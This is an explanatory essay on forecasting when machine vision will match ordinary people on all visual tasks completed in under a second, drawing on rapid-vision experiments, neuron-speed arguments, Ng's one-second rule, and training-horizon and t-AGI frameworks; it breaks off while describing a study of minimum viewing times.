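# When Will Machine Vision Match People on Every Visual Task They Complete in Under a Second?

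## What exactly is being forecast?

The forecast is the date when machines will match people on every visual task that people complete in under a second. It concerns computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images and video. One difficulty is that a digital image is a grid of numbers for colour and brightness, and nothing in the grid marks which numbers belong to a dog and which to the sofa it is lying on. People separate the two without noticing. They can also glance at a street and recognise that it is a street, that a bus is about to pull out, and that the couple by the kiosk are arguing.

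Vision programs used to do one job each, such as finding faces or reading number plates. The strongest general systems are now vision-language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Anyone can ask such a model a new question in ordinary words without retraining it, so it now makes sense for one forecast to cover all brief visual judgements.

Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with an answer key and a scoring rule. A famous vision benchmark is the ImageNet Challenge, a yearly object-recognition contest that ran from 2010 to 2017. As Li and Krishna recount in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* (2022), entrants trained their programs on the same labelled photographs, then tested them on unlabelled ones that the programs had never processed. The contest ended once the best models reached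 97.3 per cent accuracy, against about 95 per cent for people. A benchmark is saturated, as this one was, when the best scores are so close to the maximum, or to the human score, that the test no longer distinguishes between systems.

Choosing a label for the main object in a photograph is one task among thousands, so the ImageNet result doesn't settle the forecast. A quick visual task is a question about an image or short clip that an ordinary person answers correctly with under a second of looking and thinking. A human baseline is the score of a described group of people under described conditions, and a machine reaches parity when it scores at least as well on the same items. The forecast excludes physical tasks such as catching a ball, which also take under a second, because the date for those depends on robotics as well as vision.

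### What "under a second" could mean

"Under a second of looking and thinking" could mean three different lengths of time. The first is the exposure, or how long the picture stays in view. The second is the response time, from the picture's appearance to the press of a key or the end of a spoken sentence. The third is the time the brain takes to work out the answer, which nobody can observe directly.

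For the same judgement, a person's reaction time can be about twenty times as long as the time the picture is shown. In *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) flashed photographs for 20 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) and had people respond if there was an animal in the picture and hold still if there wasn't. People were right 94 per cent of the time on photographs they had never seen before, with a median reaction time of 445 milliseconds. Electrical recordings of brain activity showed a signal specific to the trials without an animal that developed roughly 150 milliseconds after the picture came on. The researchers reasoned that the brain must already have told the two kinds of picture apart by then, so the visual part of the job takes less than 150 milliseconds. Roughly 300 of the 445 milliseconds went on what came afterwards, including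 the movement.

Even specialists confuse these durations. Li and Krishna write that "humans can detect animals within just twenty milliseconds", but that is almost certainly how long the image was flashed. The brain takes several times longer to do anything with it.

Exposure time alone is a poor test of quickness because it can understate how long a task takes. Someone shown 17 × 24 for a fifth of a second will read it without trouble, then spend half a minute multiplying. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* grades the difficulty of images by an exposure measure called minimum viewing time, the shortest flash after which most people can identify what an image shows. Response time can overstate how long a task takes, since a person may grasp a scene at once but need ten seconds to type a description.

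The forecast concerns the time people spend looking and thinking, which experimenters can only measure indirectly. If people press the correct key within a second of the picture appearing, they must have finished looking and thinking within that second. If they take longer, they may still have finished within a second and spent the rest of the time typing or searching for a word. A workable test would have the person read the question first, then show the picture for at most a second. The person would have to start answering promptly but could take as long as they needed to finish the sentence.

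### How much people see in a glance

A second is a long viewing time by laboratory standards. People's eyes jump to a new point three or four times a second, so a one-second view gives them three or four separate looks at the picture. Most of the relevant experiments allow only one look.

A flashed picture leaves a trace in the visual system that can outlast the flash by 200 or 300 milliseconds. To measure a single look, experimenters usually cut this trace short with a mask, a second pattern that immediately follows the picture and interrupts the processing. Thorpe's team used no mask, so their subjects could process each picture for rather longer than the 20 milliseconds it was on screen.

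Mary Potter, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found a way round this in the 1970s. She showed pictures in a rapid stream, a method called rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP), so that each picture masked the one before it. Viewers given only a name, such as "picnic", could detect a matching picture that stayed on the screen for 125 milliseconds. *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture* (Potter, Wyble and colleagues, 2013) tested shorter durations. In the first experiment, 32 people watched sequences of six unfamiliar photographs at 80, 53, 27 or 13 milliseconds each and reported whether one of them had fitted a description like "bear catching fish". Half the viewers got the description just before the sequence and half just after it. Both groups beat chance at every speed.

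Beating chance is a low bar, though. When viewers said they had seen the target, they picked the right picture out of a pair 73 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The 13-millisecond figure is also in doubt. Photographs contain stretches of sky and wall that mask very little, and when other researchers repeated the experiment with masks made entirely of dense coloured lines, they found no sign that people could detect anything at 13 or 27 milliseconds, though people still could at 53. So about a twentieth of a second of properly interrupted viewing is sometimes enough for some understanding of a picture, but a quick visual task requires a good deal more, because the answer must be correct.

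In *What do we perceive in a glance of a real-world scene?*, Fei-Fei, Iyer and colleagues (2007) asked people to report whatever they had seen in briefly shown photographs. Twenty-two students at the California Institute of Technology each viewed 90 grey-scale photographs, mostly snapshots from personal websites. Each photograph appeared for one of seven durations between 27 and 500 milliseconds, followed immediately by a mask, and the student then typed a description with no time limit. Five scorers checked all 1,980 descriptions against a list of 105 attributes, from "shading" to "social interaction", and marked which ones each description mentioned and whether it got them right.

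The researchers treated 107 milliseconds as a stand-in for a single look and 500 milliseconds as enough time to take in most of a scene's contents. People recognized a long list of attributes about as well with the shorter view. They could say that a scene was outdoors, that it was an office, a restaurant or a city street, that it contained people, and that those people were playing a sport or talking to one another. They were much less reliable at 107 milliseconds in reporting birds, dogs, cats, shops and water scenes. At short durations they also tended to mistake indoor scenes for outdoor ones. The extra time helped greatly with cluttered pictures.

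"About as well" here means that a statistical test found no difference. Each test compared the averages of only five scorers, so it could have missed modest differences. On the other hand, free description understates what people perceive, because they forget details before typing them and tend to summarise.

The experiments appear to conflict. Thorpe's subjects spotted animals after a 20-millisecond flash, while Fei-Fei's struggled with dogs and cats at 107 milliseconds. The mask explains part of the difference, and the question probably explains the rest. Thorpe's subjects knew to look for an animal of any kind, whereas Fei-Fei's didn't know what was coming and had to name the kind themselves. Potter and colleagues found the same effect within one experiment, where viewers who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds did substantially better if they knew the target in advance than if they learned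 it afterwards. A machine receives the question with the image, so a fair human baseline should let people read the question before the picture appears. This also keeps reading time from counting towards the one-second limit.

### Whose score, and which machine

"As well as people" leaves open which people. The natural choice is an ordinary adult with normal eyesight, though a trained person is the obvious alternative. The choice makes little difference to speed on the simplest tasks. In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001) trained people for three weeks on a set of photographs and found that they categorised new scenes just as fast as the familiar ones. Training does widen the range of things a person can do at a glance. A keen birdwatcher can name a species from a silhouette, but most people cannot, so naming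 the species is not a quick visual task if the standard is an ordinary adult.

Another candidate is the majority vote of several people, and this changes the target a great deal. Suppose each person answers correctly 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent. The majority of five such people is then right with probability

10(0.9)³(0.1)² + 5(0.9)⁴(0.1) + (0.9)⁵ ≈ 0.991.

The error rate falls from 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. Real people tend to get the same items wrong, so the true gain is smaller, but a machine could still pass the average individual years before it passed the panel. Fei-Fei and colleagues classed a photograph as indoor or outdoor according to what most of their subjects reported after 500 milliseconds. That's a reasonable way to build an answer key, but if the majority's answers define what is correct, the majority scores 100 per cent by construction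 and a machine can at best tie with it. The average individual is the better yardstick, provided that someone describes who the individuals were. Fei-Fei's were "highly motivated" university students. A bored, poorly paid crowd would probably set an easier target.

The forecast should require a single system to do every task, because otherwise a person would be doing part of the work. A collection of specialist programs can handle many tasks, but someone has to look at each question and choose the right program, and that choice is part of what people do when they glance at a scene. If software makes the choice, the programs and that software can reasonably count as one system.

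Parity here means matching people's accuracy, however long the machine takes. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of judgements that people make intuitively, let each request to a model run for up to 1,200 seconds, and the models produced an average of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per question. The forecast leaves out speed because a model that needs five minutes to get the right answer today may well need five seconds after a few rounds of engineering. Parity at human speed, which matters for uses such as braking a car, is a harder target with a later date.

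### When the forecast comes true

Even with all of that fixed, "every visual task" has at least three readings, and they could easily resolve years apart.

On the average reading, the forecast resolves when one system matches the human mean over a broad sample of quick visual tasks. On the every-category reading, it resolves when the system matches people in each listed category, such as counting small groups, judging depth, and reading expressions. On the strict reading, it resolves when nobody can construct a new category of quick visual task on which people reliably beat the system.

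A machine can match people's average score while doing much worse than them in one category. If people score 95 per cent on each of ten equally weighted categories, a machine that scores 99 per cent on nine and 60 per cent on the tenth has a mean of 95.1 per cent. It would count as matching people by the average standard, even though it trails them by 35 percentage points on the tenth category.

Noise is a problem for the every-category reading. If a machine is exactly as good as people in each of twenty categories, sampling luck will put its measured score below theirs in about half of them, and the chance that it matches or beats them in all twenty is about one in a million. Taken literally, the rule would almost certainly reject a machine that had reached parity. A sensible version must allow a margin of error in each category. It must also fix the list of categories beforehand, because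 broad categories can hide failures and dividing them very finely increases the number of failures counted.

Tests can show that the strict reading hasn't been met, but they can't prove that it has. A usable version therefore needs a stated period of open challenge, such as a year in which anyone may submit a new category and a panel of ordinary people is tested on the same items as the machine. Still, the strict reading is closest to what "every" ordinarily means. People often disagree about the date only because they are using different readings.

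### Five questions about one photograph

A photograph of a busy street might show parked cars, shopfronts, a few pedestrians, and a flock of birds on a wire. The same photograph can be used for both quick and slow tasks, because how long a task takes depends on the question as well as the picture.

*What is that in front of the bakery?* It's a bicycle, large and in plain view. This is one of the clearest cases of a task people complete in under a second, and experiments on rapid vision directly support it. If the bicycle were a small shape behind two prams and a bin, people might need several seconds to find it, and the forecast would exclude the question.

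Whether people can count the birds on a wire in under a second depends on how many there are. *Aging and Visual Counting* found that younger adults counting dots took about 52 milliseconds per dot up to roughly three dots and about 359 milliseconds for each one after that. At those rates, counting 23 birds would take 3 × 52 + 20 × 359 milliseconds, or a little over seven seconds, though this extrapolates well beyond the handful of dots the rates are based on. Small numbers are much faster. *Enumerating the forest before the trees* found that people need to see a display for 32 milliseconds to reach 75 per cent accuracy with one item, 110 with three and 209 with four. Rough estimates are also quick, since accuracy on an estimation task stayed around 80 per cent however briefly the display appeared. People can therefore very likely judge quickly whether there are more than ten birds on the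 wire, even when there are 23.

Guo and colleagues say people can tell with a quick peek whether the blue car in a photograph would fit in the gap between two parked ones, though their definition of an intuitive judgement requires speed without setting a number of seconds. This is surely true when the gap is half a car's length or two car lengths, but when the car would fit with a hand's breadth to spare, people slow down, compare, and get it wrong. The sensible course is to show the photograph to a group of people for one second and keep the question only if nearly all of them answer correctly.

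The question *What does the sign at the far end of the street say?* doesn't qualify, because a person needs more than a second to find the sign, lean in or enlarge the picture, and puzzle out a few blurred letters. If the image has too few pixels to show the letters, there is no human baseline. Reading a large "STOP" in the foreground would qualify, but a paragraph of parking regulations would take too long to read, however sharp the print.

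*Who is angry?* People can answer this quickly, but not always correctly. Fei-Fei's students could report social interactions after 107 milliseconds. Even with posed photographs of single faces, though, people identify happiness far more reliably than fear or surprise, with anger somewhere in between, and a scowling pedestrian may only have the sun in his eyes. Guo and colleagues interpret their results on emotion and intent as agreement with their annotators' judgement, and don't claim to know what the people in the pictures felt. "Who looks angry?" avoids the problem because the correct answer is whatever most viewers say. When a face or a raised fist is in plain view, answering that question is a quick visual task.

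## Why might tasks that take people under a second be automated first?

Researchers have given four main reasons for expecting machines to match people on quick tasks before slow ones. First, neurons are slow, so the brain can't take many steps in a task that people finish quickly. Second, people can supply correct answers to quick tasks cheaply. Third, a trainer working on a quick task finds out sooner whether a change to the machine has helped. Fourth, a short task offers fewer chances to make a mistake. These reasons concern the order in which machines will match people on tasks, and none is enough by itself to predict a date.

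### Ten steps in a tenth of a second

The best-known version of the argument from slow neurons comes from Ilya Sutskever, who helped create the AlexNet image-recognition network in 2012 and later co-founded OpenAI. It concerns neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total and sends the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer gives the right output.

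Guerzhoy (2016), in *Overview*, taught the argument to students at the University of Toronto from Sutskever's own slides. With one unstated premise filled in, it runs as follows:

1. A neuron fires at most about 100 times a second.
2. People can solve simple perceptual tasks in 0.1 seconds.
3. So while a person solves such a task, the brain has time for a sequence of at most 10 firings.
4. One layer of an artificial network can do the work of one round of firing.
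5. So a big 10-layer network can do anything a person can do in 0.1 seconds.

Only the fourth line is missing from the slides. Sutskever repeated the argument in December 2024 at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. *The Future of AI* (2024), a blog post about that talk, lists among his assumptions that artificial and biological neurons are similar.

Billions of neurons can fire at the same moment, but a neuron that depends on another's output has to wait for it. The limit of 10 therefore applies to steps that must happen in sequence, not to how much work the brain does in parallel. The forecast allows people a full second, so the same calculation gives 100 × 1 = 100 steps, which would correspond to a network with 100 layers.

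Sutskever called this an old argument in an interview with Beyer (2015), in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, and said he had seen a paper on it from the early 1980s. He may well have meant *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982), by Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard of the University of Rochester. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987) gave the arithmetic behind what they called the "hundred-step-rule" in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. Neurons take a few milliseconds to do anything, so at five milliseconds per step the brain has time for 500 ÷ 5 = 100 steps. The best AI programs of the day needed millions of steps for the same tasks and were far less general.

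Feldman used the hundred-step rule to reject theories of the brain. *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (Feldman, 1986) pointed out that a brain working like an ordinary computer, which fetches instructions from memory and carries them out one after another, would be too slow by many orders of magnitude. Sutskever used the rule more boldly, to make a prediction about machines. That prediction could fail even if the rule holds for the brain, because each of the brain's steps might do something that no artificial layer can do.

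A small number of steps also doesn't guarantee that a network is small enough to build. Two layers can answer any yes-or-no question about a black-and-white image if the first layer has a separate unit for every image whose answer is yes. But a picture of only 10 × 10 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions, so nobody could build such a network. The brain uses few steps and a limited number of neurons. Feldman put the number at about 10¹¹ and noted that each eye sends the brain about 10⁶ fibres. A brain with one neuron for every possible line between two points on the retina would need 10¹² of them, ten times as many as it has. So a compact solution must exist, at least in brain tissue. Sutskever's conclusion gives the number of layers a machine would need, but the word "big" doesn't specify how many units each layer needs.

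### What a single neuron can do

The assumption that one layer can compute as much as one round of firing is doubtful. A neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, receives thousands of inputs along branching fibres called dendrites, which do a lot of processing before signals reach the cell body.

In *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, Beniaguev and his co-authors (2023) trained artificial networks to predict, to the millisecond, when a detailed computer simulation of one large cortical neuron would fire. They needed a network of five to eight layers. When they removed one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) was enough. *Functional Connectome* (2022) reports that the best network for the full neuron had seven hidden layers of 128 units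 each.

If each round of firing needs seven layers, Sutskever's 10-layer network becomes a 70-layer one. The table shows how the number of layers changes with the time available and the assumed speed of a neuron. One of the times it includes is 150 milliseconds, which Thorpe's animal-detection experiment suggested is enough for the brain to do the visual part of the task.

| Time available | Steps of 10 ms | Steps of 5 ms | Layers, at seven per 10 ms step |
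|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| 0.15 s | 15 | 30 | 105 |
| 0.5 s | 50 | 100 | 350 |
| 1 s | 100 | 200 | 700 |

The seven may be an overestimate, because it depends on the kind of network used to imitate the neuron. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a model with internal memory that fades over time, much as a real neuron's does. A version with a few thousand adjustable parameters matched a detailed simulation of the same type of neuron, while the earlier kind of network had needed millions. The smaller size doesn't settle the question of depth, because the model feeds its memory back into itself at every time step, so its output can still depend on a long chain of earlier steps.

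Researchers also disagree about whether perception needs millisecond precision. Feldman thought the brain too noisy for fine timing to carry much information. He estimated that a neuron firing 100 times a second conveys about five bits, enough to pick out one letter of the alphabet. The central idea of Beniaguev's thesis is that single neurons respond to precise patterns in time. If he is right, counting firings misses much of the information neurons pass to one another.

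Either way, I think these findings do less damage to Sutskever's conclusion than they first appear to.

In Beniaguev's experiment, artificial units reproduced what a neuron does, so complex neurons increase the computation a machine needs but don't put the task beyond it. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, give some idea of the increase. They built networks from units of adjustable complexity and held the total number of parameters fixed. Moderately complex units did better than very simple or very complex ones. When they quadrupled the number of parameters allowed in a layer, their best design went from 512 units with 15 memory cells each to 1,024 units with 25. Adding more units of the same kind also steadily improved the results. Their tasks were adding two spoken digits and predicting the next character of a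 Wikipedia article, so the best trade-off for images could be different.

Machines can also run through more than 10 or even 700 layers in sequence by writing out their reasoning, because a model normally runs through all its layers once for each token it writes. The models that Guo and colleagues tested wrote about 4,000 tokens of reasoning per question, so they could perform thousands of times more steps in sequence than one pass through the network allows.

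### Loops in the visual cortex

In the network on Sutskever's slides, signals travel only from the image to the answer, whereas the cortex has many loops. Beniaguev describes dense connections among neurons within the same layers of cortex, and large output neurons that receive incoming signals on one set of dendrites and feedback from distant areas on another.

These loops appear to matter even for a glance. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence That Recurrent Circuits Are Critical*, collected hundreds of images on which people and monkeys outperformed one-way networks. They recorded activity in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway. For the images the networks did poorly on, activity that could be used to identify the object emerged about 30 milliseconds later than for comparison images that the animals recognised equally well. One-way networks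 also predicted this late activity poorly. These results suggest that the brain was using the extra time to send signals round its loops.

But thirty milliseconds is only three of Sutskever's steps, and even with loops the brain has time for only 10 rounds of firing in a tenth of a second. If a signal goes round a loop three times, an engineer can lay the loop out as three successive layers with the same weights. Kar and colleagues found that very deep one-way networks predicted the late activity better than shallower ones did, which fits this reply.

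Loops let a network use fewer connections, because the same ones do several rounds of work. Spieler and colleagues found that once their units had enough connections from the input, almost all further improvement came from adding connections between the units. That result comes from the Wikipedia task, but it suggests that a one-way network may need to be much larger than the brain's version of the same solution.

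### Suitable weights may exist without anyone finding them

Sutskever could be right about all of this and people might still be unable to build the machine, because his argument is about what a network could do with the right weights. Training has to find those weights among an enormous number of wrong ones.

He drew this distinction himself in the interview with Beyer, where he said the primary question was whether a model could solve the problem "for some setting of its parameters". If it could, the rest was "only a matter of getting the data and training it". The word "only" understates the difficulty of that step. The slides contain a stronger claim, that "success is guaranteed" with a large enough network, set of labelled examples and budget for processors. No failure could refute this claim, because one can always reply that the data set was too small.

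Sutskever had some evidence for his confidence. In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Ilya Sutskever*, he traced the idea to 2010, when his colleague James Martens trained a 10-layer network from scratch. Sutskever took this as a sign that training would work, and mainly doubted whether anyone had enough computing power. He was pragmatic about whether artificial neurons are like real ones: "let's just assume it is and roll with it."

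How quickly people do a task depends on how much work the brain must do at that moment, and it reveals very little about how hard the ability was to acquire. Evolution and years of looking at things set up the connections that let someone recognise a dog in a tenth of a second. A task can therefore be quick for people and very hard for a machine to learn, which is one explanation of Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with what people find easy.

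The argument from neurons makes it likely that a machine of reasonable depth can do quick visual tasks. For it to also support the claim that quick tasks come first, depth has to be what limits machines. Ten minutes of thought would allow 60,000 steps of 10 milliseconds each, so ten-minute tasks would have to wait if long chains of steps were the bottleneck. If the bottleneck is learning, the order could be different. Sutskever has since drawn a similar line between quick and slow thought. In the 2024 talk, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI reasoning*, he described what the brain does in a tenth of a second as intuition, said that deep learning had essentially been copying it, and treated reasoning as newer and less predictable.

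### Ng's one-second rule

Andrew Ng founded the Google Brain research team and later ran AI at the Chinese search company Baidu. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*, Ng (2016) gave business executives a rule of thumb: if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or in the near future. His examples were spotting suspicious behaviour on security video, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts online.

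The rule rests on Ng's claim that almost all of AI's recent progress came from systems that take an input A and quickly produce a simple response B. For example, A might be a photograph and B whether it contains a person. Developers build such a system by supervised learning, in which they show it many examples of A with the correct B. Ng wrote that a photo tagger requires anywhere from tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, and that speech recognition requires tens of thousands of hours of transcribed audio.

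He didn't explain why the limit should be one second, but the reason is fairly clear. Someone who answers at once hasn't looked anything up, asked a colleague or worked through a series of intermediate results, so everything specific to the case must have been in the input. Quick answers also take less time to collect. At one label a second, a person could in principle label 100,000 pictures in about 28 hours, or about 139 hours at a more realistic five seconds each. If each answer took an hour of expert work, the same number would take 100,000 hours, or 50 years for someone working 2,000 hours a year.

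This reasoning depends on what labels cost, and human thinking time is only a rough guide to that. A borrower may take ten years to repay a loan or default on it, but a bank already has records of thousands of finished loans and their outcomes. Predicting defaults is therefore a good candidate for supervised learning, even though people find it slow and difficult. The rule also fails in the other direction. People can tell at a glance that a car is about to hit a pedestrian, but such events are rare. If one clip in 10,000 shows one, a collection of 100,000 clips contains about ten examples, and someone has to search the whole collection to find them.

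A more serious gap between Ng's rule and the forecast is that the rule applies to one task at a time, for which a developer chooses the input (A) and output (B) and collects the data. The forecast requires a single system for every quick visual task, including tasks nobody thought to collect labels for. These tasks are endless, so no team can label data for all of them.

Vision-language models have considerably weakened this objection. They learn from huge collections of images and accompanying text, and users can then ask about things for which no one prepared a data set. But the developer no longer controls which questions can be answered from the training data. People who write captions typically mention what they found interesting, so the caption for a photograph of a birthday party will include the child's name and perhaps the cake, but rarely which of two chairs is nearer the camera.

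Ng also set a lower standard for success than matching people. A program that flags abusive posts can save a company a lot of money even if it misses some that any person would catch. Ng added that quick tasks are usually part of a larger business process, and that it is also important to work out how they connect to the rest of it. One could accept his rule and still expect closing the last few percentage points between useful automation and human accuracy to take many years.

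### How soon the trainer finds out

Even with unlimited labels, short tasks have an advantage in training. Ajeya Cotra made this precise using the concept of effective horizon length in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a report on how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. A task's effective horizon length is the average amount of experience a model must process before one can tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse.

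For naming the object in a photograph, the effective horizon is very short, since the model gives an answer and the trainer can score it immediately. For running a company, it might be months, because a change in how the model makes decisions shows up in the accounts only after many decisions have played out. Cotra's estimate of the cost of training has roughly this form:

training computation ≈ computation per second of running × effective horizon in seconds × number of samples

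Suppose a model performs 10¹⁵ operations for each second it runs and needs 10¹² samples to train. Training takes 10²⁷ operations with a horizon of one second and 3.6 × 10³⁰ with a horizon of one hour, because each sample requires 3,600 times as many operations.

Delay matters as well as cost. One copy of a system working at human speed can attempt 86,400 one-second tasks in a day, but only 24 one-hour tasks. Developers can run many copies at once and speed up anything that happens entirely inside a computer, but they can't speed up a customer's decision or a growing season.

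A task's effective horizon is different from its length. A novel takes months to write, but a language model can learn from text one word at a time, with a score for every word, so much of its training has a very short horizon. Some quick human judgements have long horizons. A person can decide in a second whether a stranger is trustworthy, but it may take years to learn whether that judgement was right. For questions about how someone *looks*, a panel of viewers can supply the answer at once, so most quick visual tasks probably have short horizons.

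Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, thinks Cotra and others exaggerated the disadvantage of long tasks. In his view, developers can train a system mostly on short tasks and then adjust it with a little training on longer ones. He put his own estimate of the computation needed for transformative AI at around 10²⁹ operations, and theirs at around 10³⁶. If horizon length explained that whole factor of 10⁷, the two horizons would differ as much as one second and nearly four months.

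Kokotajlo's objection is a reason to expect long tasks to be automated sooner, but not to expect short tasks to be automated later. It relies on systems becoming good at short tasks and then generalising, so someone who agrees with him should still expect most short tasks to come first, with the long ones close behind. However, the forecast covers every short visual task, and a system can learn to complete long tasks without learning every kind of short one. Writing software for an hour, for example, doesn't require judging whether a sofa will fit through a door.

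### How mistakes accumulate

The last argument is simple arithmetic. Suppose that a task consists of *n* steps, that a machine gets each step right with probability *p*, that its mistakes are independent, and that one mistake ruins the whole task. The machine then succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. A step here is one second of a person's work, rather than a single round of neurons firing. With *p* = 0.99:

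| Length of task | Steps | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1 minute | 60 | about 0.55 |
| 1 hour | 3,600 | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

A machine that almost never fails at one-second tasks would fail at nearly half of one-minute tasks and virtually all hour-long ones. To have an even chance of finishing an hour-long task, it could make a mistake in only about one of every 5,200 one-second steps.

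The hour-long figure is unrealistic because people and machines can both notice and correct mistakes. If the machine corrects 90 per cent of its mistakes, the chance of an uncorrected mistake at each step falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. It then completes about 94 per cent of the one-minute tasks and nearly 3 per cent of the one-hour ones. If it corrects 99 per cent of its mistakes, it completes about 70 per cent of the one-hour tasks. Success at long tasks therefore depends at least as much on correcting mistakes as on the accuracy of each step.

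An early mistake in a task can also make later ones more likely, because it can put a system in a situation unlike anything in its training. Solving the same problem in one step avoids this risk.

A bigger problem for a forecast about matching people is that people make mistakes too. If a person and a machine both have *p* = 0.99 and recover equally well, they will perform equally well on tasks that take a second, a minute or an hour. The formula predicts that machines will become reliable on short tasks first, but not that they will match people on those tasks first.

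The formula does show that small differences grow over many steps. If *p* is 0.99 for the person and 0.98 for the machine, the machine trails by one percentage point on a single step. Over 60 steps, the person succeeds about 55 per cent of the time and the machine about 30 per cent. A gap too small to detect on a benchmark of quick tasks could therefore be obvious on longer ones. But strict parity is no easier to reach on one-second tasks. People get most quick visual tasks right, so a machine can make very few errors before it falls behind.

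### Ngo's t-AGI framework

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, combined several of these ideas into a general scale of progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. He proposed replacing the single AGI threshold with a series of time limits. A system is a *t*-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time *t* to do the task.

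A 1-second AGI would have to beat experts at recognising objects, answering trivia questions, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and having basic intuitions about physics, such as what happens when someone pushes a string. A 1-minute AGI would have to answer questions about short videos and justify an opinion. A 1-hour AGI would have to do problem sets and most white-collar tasks, such as diagnosing a patient. A 1-month AGI would have to do tasks such as supervising a large project or founding a startup.

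Ngo expected progress to move up this scale partly because, as Cotra argued, long tasks need more computation to train on and yield less data. He also thought that language models drift further from their training data as an episode gets longer. Finally, he thought that staying coherent over time is very hard, because people still struggle with it even though evolution presumably selected strongly for it. One commenter replied that people have had the tools of abstract thought for only about 50,000 years, so evolution has had little time to make them good at long, complicated plans. If so, human incoherence isn't much evidence that coherence will be hard for machines.

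Like the forecast, Ngo's scale limits the person's time but barely limits the machine's. It is easier to satisfy than the forecast, though, because it requires success only on *most* cognitive tasks. Someone could agree with Ngo that the systems of 2023 were already 1-second AGIs and still point to dozens of visual tasks on which those systems failed. His scale compares machines with experts, who set a higher standard than ordinary adults on specialised questions but have no particular advantage in telling which of two cups is nearer.

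Ngo also predicted that, for any *t*, the first 100*t*-AGIs would be far better than any human at tasks that take only time *t*. If he is right, machines that match experts on tasks lasting 100 seconds should already be far better than any human at tasks lasting one second. A system that did expert work for hours but often misjudged things people see at a glance would be evidence against this prediction.

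### A second of judgement and the months behind it

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, objected that a one-second limit leaves out the years of learning that can make a quick answer possible. Ed Witten, a leading string theorist, could instantly answer many questions in his field that no AI of the time could handle, because he had spent years building up his intuitions. A chess grandmaster who looks at a board for one second also draws on years of study.

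Byrnes's best example came from his own work helping to design a strange new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. After a month or two, if someone suggested a laser with lower peak power, he could immediately start listing the consequences, even if the question had never come up before. He argued that the important ability was whatever he had been doing during those months, and that the one second of thought just made use of it. He suggested comparing AI with a person who begins the task knowing only things that appear on the internet many times.

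Ngo replied that his framework already covers this, because a month of original lidar research is a one-month task and so requires a 1-month AGI. He thought it unfair to test a machine only on the questions that one expert has just spent a month on. If the questions covered lidar in general, GPT-4 would probably know plenty that the expert didn't.

Byrnes then proposed asking Witten to pose a string-theory question that no AI could answer, and then to answer it himself. Ngo replied that an AI could equally well pose a question that no human could answer in one second. Byrnes thought that was cheating, because the AI could not answer Witten's question however long it had. Ngo thought the whole point of the framework was to compare a machine with unlimited time to a person with limited time.

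Byrnes and Ngo ended up closer to agreement than this suggests. Byrnes argued more broadly that tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ enormously in difficulty. He expected language models to be able to summarise a 10,000-page book soon, but thought a month of original lidar research would be beyond them without new algorithms. Ngo agreed that tasks of the same length wouldn't all be automated at once, but he still expected them to be automated closer together than someone who didn't use his framework would predict.

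The forecast uses an ordinary adult as its standard, which excludes Witten and the grandmaster. Byrnes's point still partly applies, because ordinary adults have had a long training too. A 20-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has had about 420 million waking seconds, enough for well over a billion glances at three or four a second. They have also picked things up, bumped into them and found out which ones fell over.

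Billions of people share this experience, unlike Witten's, and they have filled the internet with photographs and videos of the same kinds of kitchen, street and crowded room. Machines can learn from these. Byrnes's lidar was hard for AI because "no remotely close analogue existed on the internet", whereas a kitchen table has millions of close analogues there. The internet may still lack details that nobody bothers to write down, such as how far a cup can hang over the edge of a table before it falls.

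## Does the time people need predict what machines find hard?

If machines master quick tasks before slow ones, their accuracy should fall as the time people need goes up. Researchers have tested this with photographs of household objects, puzzles about shapes, and software jobs that take people days. The prediction holds fairly well among tasks of the same kind but poorly across different kinds, which is a problem for a forecast that covers every quick visual task.

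### Photographs that take longer to recognise

*How hard are computer vision datasets?*, by David Mayo and his colleagues at MIT, reports a large test of this within vision. The team collected 200,382 judgements from 2,647 people online, using 4,771 photographs of 50 kinds of household object, such as hammers, lemons and safety pins. About half the photographs came from ImageNet, whose pictures come from the web. The rest came from ObjectNet, for which paid online workers photographed things in their homes. Each picture appeared for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or 10 seconds, followed by a mask. The viewer then picked the object from a list of 50 names, with no time limit. Guessing would succeed 2 per cent of the time.

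The researchers chose 17 milliseconds because it is a single frame on an ordinary screen, which redraws itself 60 times a second. People take about 250 milliseconds to start moving their eyes to a new point, so the five short flashes allowed only one look. The 10-second view was a check that people could recognise the object at all. Seven people saw each photograph at each duration. A photograph's minimum viewing time was the shortest duration at which most of them named the object correctly.

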